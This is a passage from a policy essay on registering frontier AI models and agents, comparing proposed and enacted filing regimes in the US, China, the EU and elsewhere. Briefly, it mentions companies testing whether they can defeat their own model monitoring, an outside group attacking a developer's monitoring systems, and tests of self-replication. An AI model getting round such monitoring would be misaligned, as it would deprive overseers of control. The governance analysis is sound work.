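- Usage: which tasks it does, whether it typically works for seconds or days without human steering, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
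- Safety mitigations: how the company monitors the model, how hard it has tried to defeat its own monitoring, and how the model scores on tests for misaligned behaviour.
- Governance: which uses the company forbids, roughly how many employees have access and how senior they are, what behaviour would cause alarm, and how the company would respond.

If a company will answer only a few of these questions, the paper prioritises how capabilities differ from public models, which safeguards are in place, which behaviours the company watches for, and how much of the training process humans review. The last seems the most useful because a company has to count something to report a proportion, whereas it can describe its safeguards in reassuring prose. Officials can also see if the proportion falls between reports.

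Developers object that such reports would expose trade secrets and weaknesses in their defences. In response, Charnock and colleagues propose giving the public a summary and sending the details to regulators or trusted outside experts through secure channels. A company could delay publishing that an internal model belongs to a new family. It could also describe how it trains a model to behave, since disclosing this carries little risk, while keeping the design of its monitoring systems private. Outside scrutiny can also help developers, as when David Rein of the evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

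The risk of encouraging a race is harder to address. If a company announced that it had moved much of its computing to internal AI research, its rivals might feel pressure to do the same. The paper proposes publishing only rough or normalised figures and, where even those might fuel a race, giving the numbers to regulators or to outsiders bound by confidentiality agreements instead.

Confidentiality addresses developers' concerns about rivals reasonably well, provided the reports don't leak, but it does less to ease their fear of the regulator. The paper accepts that officials may still find a company's practices inadequate, but it argues that companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because false statements would be on the written record. That seems optimistic, since the paper also says that outsiders can rarely check a report on internal use without access to the models and the systems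 around them.

### Models, families and versions

A registry also has to decide what one entry describes. GPT-3 was a family of eight models when OpenAI published it, with sizes spanning three orders of magnitude, and the name has since come to cover at least fifty. A full entry for each would create too much paperwork. McKernon and colleagues take their approach from drug registration, where the FDA lets a company register medicines together if they have the same active ingredient and differ only in dose.

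Developers would group similar models into a family. The family's entry would describe its most capable version on each measurable dimension: size, compute, data and specific dangerous abilities. A new version would need a full entry if it exceeded the previous best by 20% on any of them. Otherwise the developer would only add the version's name to the list. For dangerous abilities, the trigger could also be a fixed score, such as 80% on a test of whether the model can copy itself and survive without help.

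The 20% rule should specify that the registrar compares each new version with the last one that had a full entry. Suppose a developer files a full entry for a model and then releases five new versions, each 19% larger than the one before. The second is 42% larger than the original, so it would need a full entry. If the registrar compared each version only with the one before it, none of the five would need a full entry, even though the last is 2.4 times the size of the original.

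The proposal suggests a full submission for versions released more than three years after the first registration. But it says that anything released after two years must go into a new family, so the two-year limit would always take effect first.

A more serious weakness is that a model can improve a great deal without growing by 20%. Fine-tuning turned GPT-3, which only continued text, into a model that could hold a conversation. Only the capability dimension would capture a change like that, and it depends on tests that McKernon and colleagues considered too weak in 2024, so for now the registry could record nothing about a major update except its name.

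Developers would have a reason to put all their models into one family. The proposal discourages this by holding every version in a family to the same security requirements and openness status. If one version later crosses a legal threshold, the extra duties apply to all of them, so a company would want to keep its weaker models in a separate family from its strongest.

An entry could also describe a system, meaning a model together with the software, instructions and tools around it. The same model does different things in a homework app and in a program that can change a bank's records. The EU's register of high-risk AI lists systems because it concerns how AI is used. A frontier registry that lists only models won't show what each model has access to.

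### Registering agents

An AI agent takes a general instruction, makes a plan and carries it out with tools, for instance by sending emails, signing contracts or running code. Hadfield wants agents registered too, but while a model registry informs the government, an agent registry would help people find someone to sue. If an agent orders goods and nobody pays, the supplier needs to know who is responsible for it, so that part of the record has to be public.

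Company registers offer a precedent, since they let a claimant serve legal papers without tracking down the shareholders. Hadfield would similarly link each agent to an accountable person or business. If legislators let agents own property and be sued in their own right, the registry would also have to record their assets. As with models, if businesses had to check that an agent was registered, the government could shut it out of the market by revoking its entry.

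*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing protocols can establish that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person had the authority to let it act. The paper proposes registering each agent as a legal object tied to at least one identified legal person, with machine-readable rules that a computer checks whenever the agent acts.

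Singapore is considering a less ambitious registry. On 4 November 2026 a member of parliament, Tin Pei Ling, proposed an open registry where anyone could check an AI agent's identity and what it is allowed to do, modelled on Singpass, the country's digital identity system for people. The minister who replied, Jasmin Lau, did not commit to creating one. The government is working with GoDaddy, Infoblox, Cloudflare and Google to see whether the domain name system, the internet's address book, could identify agents, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore exploring adapting web domain name system to track AI agents*. The results will help it decide whether it needs a national registry.

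Biometric Update's *Singapore explores internet domain system to identify and track AI agents* describes how the four companies had already demonstrated a way to verify agents during transactions across separate platforms. Malay Mail's *Singapore rolls out AI agent registry* (2026) reports that Singapore is also building a registry for its civil servants' agents, which will track who owns each agent and what it does.

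Using the domain name system makes sense because nearly every online business already depends on it. But control of a web address doesn't prove legal responsibility for everything an agent does under it, so the question Blycha and colleagues raise would remain open. An entry for every copy of an agent also looks unworkable, because a user can start a hundred copies and delete them the same day. An entry for each operator, with a list of what its agents may do, would be manageable, but it wouldn't identify which copy did the damage.

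### Choosing a schedule

A filing can follow an event or the calendar, and most designs use some of both.

| When the developer files | Where the idea comes from | What officials gain | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Practice for drug trials, pesticides and nuclear plants | Time to ask questions before the model exists | Plans change, and nobody has results to report |
| Before public release | McKernon and colleagues | Final figures and test results | Nothing on unreleased models |
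| Twice a year | McKernon and colleagues, for updates | A regular check on old entries | Entries can be six months out of date |
| Every quarter | US Commerce Department, 2024 | Past activity and future plans | More paperwork, even when little has changed |
| On significant change, or every 90 days if sooner | Charnock and colleagues, for internal use | News of big changes as they happen | The developer judges what is significant |

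McKernon and colleagues reject unconditional quarterly filing. They think it would put constant administrative pressure on developers and add little safety information beyond what release filings and twice-yearly updates already provide. They also reject gaps of a year or more between filings, because the entries would become outdated.

The argument against quarterly reports holds for released models, because each new version comes with its own filing, but internal use has no release date to trigger a filing. If a company's unreleased models are about two months ahead of its public ones, as the America First Policy Institute estimated, officials who hear about them only twice a year could miss a whole generation. California and New York have chosen quarterly summaries for the risks of internal use.

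Charnock and colleagues discuss defining "significant change" in terms of a safety case, a structured argument that a developer's use of a model is acceptably safe. The developer would publish its safety case and file a new report whenever something undermines that argument. A big jump in capability would call for a full report. In a quarter with little change, the developer could mostly reaffirm the previous report. It would still have to report any new privileged task, even if it believed the existing safety case covered that task.

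### The federal rule that never took effect

The US government came closest to regular reporting under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies that were developing powerful general-purpose models or intended to, and from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. In January 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified, and that September it proposed making the reports regular.

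A training run of more than 10^26 operations triggered the duty to report a model, as Inside Government Contracts' *Every Quarter on the Quarter* (2024) explains. For clusters the trigger was computing speed, with a threshold that the 2023 order had provisionally set at 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at exactly that speed would need 10^6 seconds, or a little under twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs use only part of a cluster's theoretical speed, so a month is more realistic. Officials would therefore learn from the cluster reports who could train a frontier model fairly quickly, whether or not they were doing so.

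Each quarter, a company would notify the bureau of anything reportable that it had done in that quarter or planned for the next six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes Reporting Requirements*. Companies that had answered the questions before would report only additions and changes. A company that no longer met the conditions would have to keep filing for nearly two years, until it had sent seven quarterly statements that nothing had changed. This would make it hard for a company to avoid reporting by pausing its work for a few months.

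The best feature of the design is that each report covers both completed and planned work, so officials could compare plans with results. An August training run would appear as a plan in the reports for January to March and April to June, and as completed work in the report for July to September. If a run disappeared between reports, officials could ask whether the company had cancelled it, shrunk it or moved it abroad.

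The order set the topics for the bureau's questions, and the Federal Register notice repeats them. Companies would describe their current and planned training and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They would also report who owned and possessed the model's weights and how they protected the weights. They would share the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do harm, and the steps they had taken in response. The relevant tests covered whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or replicate itself. The bureau could also ask for other information on safety, reliability or national security.

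The federal questions covered plans, hardware and possession of the weights in more depth than McKernon and colleagues' form. The order required reporting of the existence, location and total computing power of each cluster, while McKernon and colleagues would leave out the location. The federal questions covered ordinary uses of a model and monitoring after release in less depth than the form.

The difference partly reflects the law behind the rule. Commerce relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information about whether American industry can support national defence. Commerce therefore argued in its notice that military suppliers need capable, reliable and secure models, and that the government must prepare for enemies who have them too. That argument has little to do with fraud or the effects of chatbots on children.

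Paul, Weiss' *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data* says the bureau expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies, all with ample resources. For them, the staff time for four reports a year costs little compared with a single training run. The security risk may have been a greater drawback, since the reports would put information about the plans and defences of every leading American developer in one place.

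*BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), a comment from the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, asked for broader quarterly reports that would give a truer picture of red-team results. It also asked for a confidential reporting channel for employees and a registry of chips. The employee channel would address a weakness in the rule, which otherwise depended on what the company chose to report.

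Comments on the proposed rule closed on 11 October 2024. It was still a proposal in mid-November, according to the entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) in AGORA, a database of AI law. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, which ended the instruction to collect the reports. Hadfield later surveyed American law and found no registration regime specifically for AI. The power to demand information came from the Defense Production Act rather than the order, so a later administration could try again without a new statute, provided Congress keeps the act in force.

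### One model through a year

A hypothetical company plans to train a model called Heron, with 500 billion active parameters, on 50 trillion tokens, which would take 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. It sends its quarterly federal reports in the month after each quarter ends. The table shows what it would file under three designs.

| Date | What the company does | Commerce proposal | McKernon and colleagues' registry | Charnock and colleagues' internal-use reports |
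|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Schedules training for April | Reports the plan | Nothing | Nothing |
| April | Starts training | Reports the plan again | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 July | Finishes, and lets Heron write code for its next training run | Reports the run | Nothing | Reports a significant change |
| 29 September | Continues the internal use | Nothing until October | Nothing | Files its 90-day report |
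| October | Releases Heron to the public | Reports on July to September, and its new plans | Files a full entry before release | Nothing, unless internal use changes |
| November | Adds 12% more compute in reinforcement learning and gives the new version wider internal powers | Nothing until January | Adds the new version's name | Reports a significant change |

Under the Commerce proposal, the bureau could send its questions in January and have answers about security before training began. By July it would know the training run had taken place. It might not learn that Heron was writing training code unless it asked, because internal use did not itself trigger a report.

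The company would first report Heron to McKernon and colleagues' registry in October, six months after training started, but would then give the fullest account of what the model is and does. November's extra training brings the total to 1.68 × 10^26 FLOP, below the 1.8 × 10^26 that would require a new full entry. The company would therefore report only the new version's name, even if that version were twice as good at breaking into computers, unless the company had run a test that showed the improvement. The following April, the company would confirm or correct its entry.

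Officials would learn from the internal-use reports in July that Heron was helping to build its successor, and in November that it had gained wider powers. If the company decided in October not to release Heron, those reports and the federal filings would continue, but the release-based registry would have no entry for it.

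## How company registration works in China, the European Union and US states

None of the three designs that would have covered Heron is in force. Companies must file with governments in China, the European Union and some US states, but the forms mostly cover who offers an AI service or what it is for. They contain much less about how the developer built the model and what the model does inside the company.

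### China's two filing systems

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), has collected filings from companies since 1 March 2022, when its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect. The rules cover algorithms that rank search results, choose videos, assign delivery riders or generate content. A company must file if its service can shape public opinion or mobilise people, a test broad enough to cover most popular apps.

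The company has ten working days after launch to fill in an online form with its name, the type of service, the field of use, the kind of algorithm, a self-assessment of security risks and a description for the public. The CAC then has 30 working days to accept a complete filing and issue a number, which the company must display on its site or app. In January 2023, rules on synthetic media extended the filing requirement to companies that generate text, images, voices or video, and to firms that supply them with the technology.

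The service is already running when the form arrives, so this is notification. The 2023 measures on generative AI similarly require providers of services to the public to assess their security and file their algorithms, but in practice the CAC added a separate procedure with a review before launch. A company applies to the CAC's office in its province and attaches a security assessment, an account of its training data, its user agreement, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Officials test the model themselves by asking it questions before the national office decides.

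A technical standard from 2024 indicates what officials look for. The company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, beginning with content that offends "core socialist values", and the model must decline at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse. Chinese officials call both procedures *beian* ("putting on file"), and English accounts often translate both as registration. But the procedure for generative AI works as a licence. Baidu opened its Ernie chatbot to the general public in August 2023 only after passing it. Companies that build an app on another company's approved model follow a shorter process through the provincial office.

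The CAC's first public list of algorithms, in August 2022, had 30 entries. By the end of 2024, the CAC had approved 302 generative AI services, 238 of them that year, and provincial offices had registered another 105 apps by the shorter route. The number of approved services passed 600 in November 2025. These totals are a poor measure of how many frontier models China has, because a bank's customer service bot counts the same as a leading developer's flagship model.

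China's registration system shows that a regulator can process hundreds of technical filings a year, including data descriptions and test results that American agencies don't receive. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) keeps that material private and publishes little beyond the name of the service, the company, the place, the date and the filing number. For algorithms, it also publishes the company's short public description.

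However, the 2023 measures exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A Chinese system like Heron could write code for its successor for months before anyone had to file anything. The rules suit a government that mainly wants to control what chatbots tell people. To track frontier development, they would need to require filing based on something other than public release.

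### The European Union's database and its notice for models

The EU AI Act creates a database of high-risk AI systems and separately requires providers to notify the European Commission about the most capable general-purpose models.

Articles 49 and 71 of the EU AI Act set up the database. Before a provider sells or puts into service a system for one of the act's listed sensitive uses, such as sorting job applicants, scoring loan applications or marking exams, it must register itself and the system. Under Annex VIII, the provider gives its name and contact details, the system's trade name and intended purpose, a short description of the data it uses and how it operates, the countries where it is available, and whether it is on sale, withdrawn or recalled. The provider also uploads the declaration that the system meets the act's requirements and, in most cases, the instructions for use.

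The provider enters this information itself, and no official has to approve the entry. Anyone can search most of the database. Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Providers of these systems enter less information. Providers of systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply, register nationally instead.

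The act lets a provider decide that a system on the list is not high-risk, for instance because it only does a narrow preparatory task, but the provider still has to register the system and give its reasons. In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing this duty. National governments wanted to keep it, and a lighter version seems to have survived the negotiations. That is the better result, because otherwise the database would have no record of companies that had wrongly exempted their systems.

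The negotiations produced the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026. It moved the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Only the earlier date affects the database, because Article 49 does not cover AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a product such as a lift or a medical device. Before December 2027, readers could learn almost nothing from a count of entries. The database will have gaps even after that, because the act generally exempts systems that were on the market before the deadline unless their design changes significantly.

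The notice for models is closer to a frontier registry. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. Heron's planned training run would use fifteen times the EU's threshold for training compute. If its developer planned to offer it in Europe, the notice would arguably be due in January, when the company scheduled the run. No other scheme in force could give officials such early warning of a particular model.

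The notice must show that the model meets the condition. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents, unless it persuades the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission must publish and update a list of models that pose systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

A notice can be short. The developer must also keep fuller documentation on architecture, parameters, training data, computing and energy use, but it hands this over only if the Commission's AI Office asks. Developers that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice have agreed to send the office a report on each model with systemic risk, normally before release. Most of the leading American companies signed the relevant chapter, but Meta refused. The Commission could therefore collect nearly everything on McKernon and colleagues' form, but it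 would have to request the information and would have no fixed date for repeating the request.

### Vietnam and South Korea

Vietnam's AI law, in force since 1 March 2026, creates a national database of AI systems. Providers classify their own systems as high, medium or low risk, and must notify the Ministry of Science and Technology through an online portal before anyone uses a high- or medium-risk system. Most systems already in use have a year to comply, and those in health, education and finance have 18 months, so the database will be incomplete until at least September 2027. As with the EU's database, the duty to notify depends on how people use a system, so a powerful model with no declared use might never appear.

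South Korea's AI Basic Act, which came into force in January 2026, requires developers of systems above a compute threshold of 10^26 operations to assess and manage the risks and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. There is no public register for these filings.

### New York's register of companies

From 1 January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the state's costs (General Business Law, section 1428, in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). This rule is close to the 2023 proposal's ban on unregistered models, but New York will register companies and their owners rather than models.

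The developer gives every name it trades under, the address of its main office and the addresses of its offices in New York. It also names three people, in order, who will answer questions from the state or other government bodies. A privately held company must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, or did in the past five years. Beneficial owners are the people or firms that control or profit from the shares, even if someone else's name is on the certificate. If the company or its parent is publicly traded, it lists only owners of 50% or more, so a subsidiary of a listed group may report little more than its parent's name.

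The ownership list goes further than McKernon and colleagues' form, which made disclosing foreign ownership optional. A developer must renew its statement after any material change, so if a foreign state's investment fund bought 6% of a private developer, New York should learn of the purchase without waiting for the ordinary renewal every two years.

The statute's list does not include any model's name, size or training, yet the developer must renew the statement whenever ownership of "the frontier model" changes hands. The office that receives the statements might be able to ask for these details itself, because section 1428 requires each statement to contain "all the information required by the office". A developer could argue in court that this phrase covers only details of the four listed items. Still, this provision is probably the easiest way for an American official to start a register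 of models without a new statute.

That office is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), inside the state's Department of Financial Services. It opened its online portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that a company sets up an account, confirms that the person filing is authorized to act for it, and submits the statement. Nothing in section 1428 lets DIGIT refuse a complete and truthful statement because it objects to the company's models.

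Registered companies will pay all direct and indirect costs of administering the law in "pro rata shares". The section doesn't specify what the shares should be proportional to. If DIGIT spent $10 million a year and ten developers split the bill equally, each would pay $1 million. If they split it by revenue, the companies with the most revenue would pay most of it. The department already charges banks and insurers for their supervision. With so few companies sharing the cost, each has a reason to watch DIGIT's budget and perhaps to lobby against its growth.

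DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. The law explicitly protects only those details, which suggests that the state could also publish the lists of owners, though it does not have to.

Nobody outside the state government seems to know who has registered so far. The Paypers named OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must use the portal but did not name any that had registered. A spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against companies that do not register. The statute provides for a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. This penalty is separate from the much larger fines for breaking the RAISE Act's safety rules.

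DIGIT will learn more from the other filings than from the register. Large developers must file a quarterly summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) describes such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Each summary is due within 30 days of the end of the quarter, so the summary for January to March 2027 should arrive by 30 April. A company can agree a different schedule with DIGIT in writing. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and members of the public can report suspected ones.

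Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* says that the state's new research centre at Binghamton University can study only what companies disclose, and that the RAISE Act won't solve this for unreleased models. That is mostly right. The quarterly summaries do cover unreleased models, but officials who read them see the company's account of its own risk assessment, and may not learn how many models the company has or what those models are doing.

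### California's reports without a register

California has collected similar summaries since January 2026 under SB 53, the law that New York copied. Large frontier developers send them to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. California does not require these developers to file a disclosure statement, list their owners or pay a fee.

As in New York, the summaries are due every three months unless the company follows another reasonable schedule. New York's office has to agree to that schedule, but a California developer can set its own and inform the state's office in writing. A developer could therefore switch to reporting twice a year more easily in California, though someone could challenge whether that schedule was reasonable.

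Both states ask for a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, quotes the phrase from the New York act. The wording lets a company decide how much assessing to do and how much detail to include in the summary. A company that had made no assessment might claim to have nothing to summarise, but it would have trouble maintaining that claim for long because it must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses these risks.

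The California summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the office will publish an annual report on safety incidents, with the information combined and the companies' names removed. Before releasing a new frontier model, developers must also publish a transparency report with the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. An official could quickly compile a decent list of released models from these reports, but the state has not assigned anyone to keep one.

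### Whether federal law will replace the state filings

The state systems may not last in this form, because the Trump administration and much of the technology industry want federal law to override them, which lawyers call pre-emption. So far the administration has acted without a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces the campaign to Executive Order 14365 of December 2025. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws.

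In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comments on a policy statement under which federal regulation would override conflicting state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, replied that the commission has no authority to override state law. None of these measures has repealed the duty to register in New York or to report in California, but they can still have an effect through the threat of litigation. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department.

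Congress could settle the matter, but it has shown little interest in simply cancelling state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A June 2026 discussion draft would have put a three-year block on state laws about how companies build AI models. Its sponsors then split it into separate bills and put the safety rules in one called the FRONTIER Act, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

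Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced this bill on 23 July with four colleagues. Large frontier developers would register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would keep a public registry of the companies that filed, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. Developers would also report catastrophic risks from their models, including risks from internal use. *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that federal officials would write the disclosure statement and charge fees to cover the cost. The design is much the same as New York's, which also registers companies.

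The federal registry in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would cover a slightly different group, because the bill defines a large developer by its spending on AI as well as its revenue. The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds and the compute threshold, but not lower them. Officials could therefore remove companies from the registry by regulation, but adding smaller developers would require another act of Congress.

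As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. According to Trahan's summary, the clause is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. Illinois's law also requires independent audits. The clause would clearly threaten the quarterly summaries. Its effect on New York's disclosure statement is less certain, because a list of addresses and shareholders has little to do with catastrophic risk. But a developer's lawyers would argue that the statement exists only to administer a catastrophic-risk law. The word "new" could also lead to disputes over whether the clause covers duties that states had already imposed.

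Trahan has since changed her position. In an outline of 19 November she proposed "floor pre-emption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but not more protective ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not accepted the changes. She had not released the full text by the end of November.

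A federal floor would be harder to apply to registration than to safety standards. New York's deadline for reporting incidents is stricter than California's because it is shorter than 15 days, but it isn't obvious that a register that lists shareholders is "more protective" than one that doesn't. If courts decided that it was, developers would register with both the federal government and New York. That would be only a minor nuisance for a handful of rich companies, particularly if officials agreed on a common form.

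The industry objects to the accumulation of such differences. At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association argued for one national standard and warned that inconsistent state rules burden smaller businesses most. His point is fair for AI law in general, but it hardly applies to New York's register, which exempts companies with revenue of $500 million or less. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, criticized the three-year bar, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI". EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

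The Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, which makes a law that only overrides state rules less likely. They will have at least 56 seats in the Senate, short of the 60 votes that most bills need, and President Trump can veto what they pass. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan interest in frontier safety but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

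Two other proposals could affect registration. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. Legislative text from the Office of Sen. Blackburn includes a public registry as part of a scheme for registering foreign AI developers, whom a state register can easily miss. Neither proposal looks likely to take effect before New York's deadline, so the large developers will probably have to register there first.

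### What no government collects

The table sets these schemes beside the federal bill.

| Scheme | What triggers a filing | Main content | Frequency | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, algorithms | Launch of an influential online service | Type and use of the algorithm, security self-assessment | Once, then on changes | Company, service, short description |
| China, generative AI | Plan to offer a service to the public | Training data, safety tests, blocked keywords | Before launch | Service, company, place, date |
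| EU, high-risk database (from December 2027) | Sale or use for a listed purpose | Purpose, data used, operation, status | Before sale or use, then kept current | Most entries, but not policing or migration |
| EU, models with systemic risk | Meeting the condition, or learning that a model will | Evidence that the model qualifies | Once per model, within two weeks | A list of models |
| Vietnam | Use of a medium- or high-risk system | Provider's own risk classification | Before use | Some information on a national portal |
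| New York, disclosure statement (from January 2027) | Large frontier developer active in the state | Names, offices, owners, contacts | Every two years, or on material change | List of companies |
| New York and California, internal use | Large frontier developer | Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments | Normally every quarter | No individual summaries |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Large frontier developer | Disclosure statement that officials would write | Not yet settled | Registry of companies |

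The largest omission is a complete list of each developer's frontier models, including those in training, in internal use or abandoned. Registration in China and in the EU's database starts only when there is a service or a use to register. New York will collect the companies' identities and an outline of their worst risks. The EU's notice comes closest to a complete list, but it covers one model at a time, and a developer that does not plan to offer a model in Europe may not have to send it.

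No scheme requires developers to report their training plans at regular intervals, as the lapsed American rule would have done every quarter. None has replaced that rule's survey of large computing clusters either. Officials therefore can't compare developers' plans with their results, or ask why a cluster large enough to train a frontier model hasn't produced one.

The jurisdictions also differ in what they collect about a model's size. An EU notice based on training compute includes the total compute used (C), and the AI Office can request the parameter count (N) and token count (D) needed to check that total with the formula C = 6ND. Chinese reviewers receive technical details about training, but only for services intended for the public. The US states don't require any of these figures in their filings.

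No government requires developers to report the details of internal use that Charnock and colleagues put first, such as how much of the training process humans review, either. A developer could mention them in its quarterly summary to New York or California, but it could also comply without doing so.

The remaining weakness is in how entries are updated. The existing registers mostly rely on the company to notice that a change is significant and report it, whereas McKernon and colleagues proposed a twice-yearly check. If an entry hasn't changed for 18 months, an official can't tell whether the model has stayed the same or the company has stopped updating the form.

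## How governments report their own AI

Governments began listing their own AI before most of them asked companies to list theirs. New York City's register dates from 2019, and Amsterdam and Helsinki put public registers online in September 2020. That December, President Trump signed Executive Order 13960, which required US federal agencies to list their uses of AI every year. Each entry on these lists usually describes a use, such as sorting benefit claims, so one model may appear in many entries and a model that isn't in use may not appear at all.

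### How a use gets onto the American list

Congress put the federal inventory requirement into law for five years in the Advancing American AI Act of 2022. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, sets the detailed rules. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), an OMB memorandum known as M-25-21, makes each agency's Chief AI Officer responsible for keeping the inventory. It also covers independent regulators, which the 2020 order left out.

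Suppose an office that pays disability benefits is buying software to rank claims by how much they need a second look. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), the agency must list the software as "pre-deployment" while it is still buying it. The entry later moves to pilot and then deployed. If the office drops the software, the agency must list it as retired for one more year and can then delete it. An agency that isn't sure whether something belongs on the list should include it.

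The form has 23 general fields. The agency describes the problem the software should solve, the expected benefits, the outputs and the data behind the model. It also names any vendor and states whether the system involves personal information and which demographic variables it uses. For deployed uses that the agency considers high-impact, the form has nine more fields on topics such as testing, independent review, monitoring and appeals. None of the fields cover the number of parameters or the training compute, so even a complete inventory couldn't serve as a registry of frontier models.

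Agencies had to send their 2025 inventories to OMB by 22 December 2025 and post public versions on their own websites by 28 January 2026. OMB checks submissions against its required fields and later combines the public versions into one file. Agencies must then update their inventories at least once a year, and OMB encourages more frequent updates. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) is a typical agency page, with one spreadsheet for individual uses and another for common commercial ones.

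The agency decides what to withhold, within limits. It may remove a use if publishing it would conflict with the law, including the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act. If only some details are sensitive, it must publish the rest. OMB forbids agencies from withholding an entry to hide inefficiency or lawbreaking, or to avoid embarrassment. These are good rules, but the public can't easily find out when an agency breaks them.

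### What the 2025 inventories contain

The combined inventory for 2025 has 3,611 uses. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports a 105% increase from 2024, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports 69%. The rates differ because the first published total for 2024 was about 1,750, but late filings raised it to 2,133, as FedScoop reported. The 69% figure is better because it includes the late filings. Government Executive counts 56 agencies that submitted, while Brookings counts 41 that documented uses.

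The largest inventories belong to a few big agencies. In the table, the figures marked "about" follow from percentages that Brookings gives.

| Agency | Uses listed for 2025 | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | about 445 | 89 support health and medical services |
| NASA | 425 | Listed 18 the year before |
| Veterans Affairs | about 370 | Has the most high-impact uses |
| Energy | 340 | Up 330% in a year |
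| Justice | about 315 | 170 support law enforcement |
| Homeland Security | about 240 | 86 support law enforcement |

NASA's inventory grew by 407 AI systems in a year, but not all of them were newly adopted. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports a NASA spokeswoman's explanation that the agency had begun to include research and development uses, partly because the reporting requirements had changed. Without NASA, the government's total grew by about 51%, compared with 70% overall. NASA also had one of the two longest agency lists in 2022, so its research projects seem to have left the inventory and later returned. Changes like this make the yearly totals a misleading measure of how fast the government is adopting AI.

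### Who decides that a use is high-impact

M-25-21 defines AI as high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Some categories of use are presumed to be high-impact. An official can decide that a particular use in one of these categories doesn't meet the definition, but must explain why in writing to the Chief AI Officer. The agency must normally publish a summary of each such decision.

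The benefits office in the example could argue that its software only sorts the queue and a clerk makes every decision, though a claimant at the bottom of the queue might wait months. M-25-21 says that human oversight doesn't by itself settle the question, but the word "principal" still leaves plenty of room for argument.

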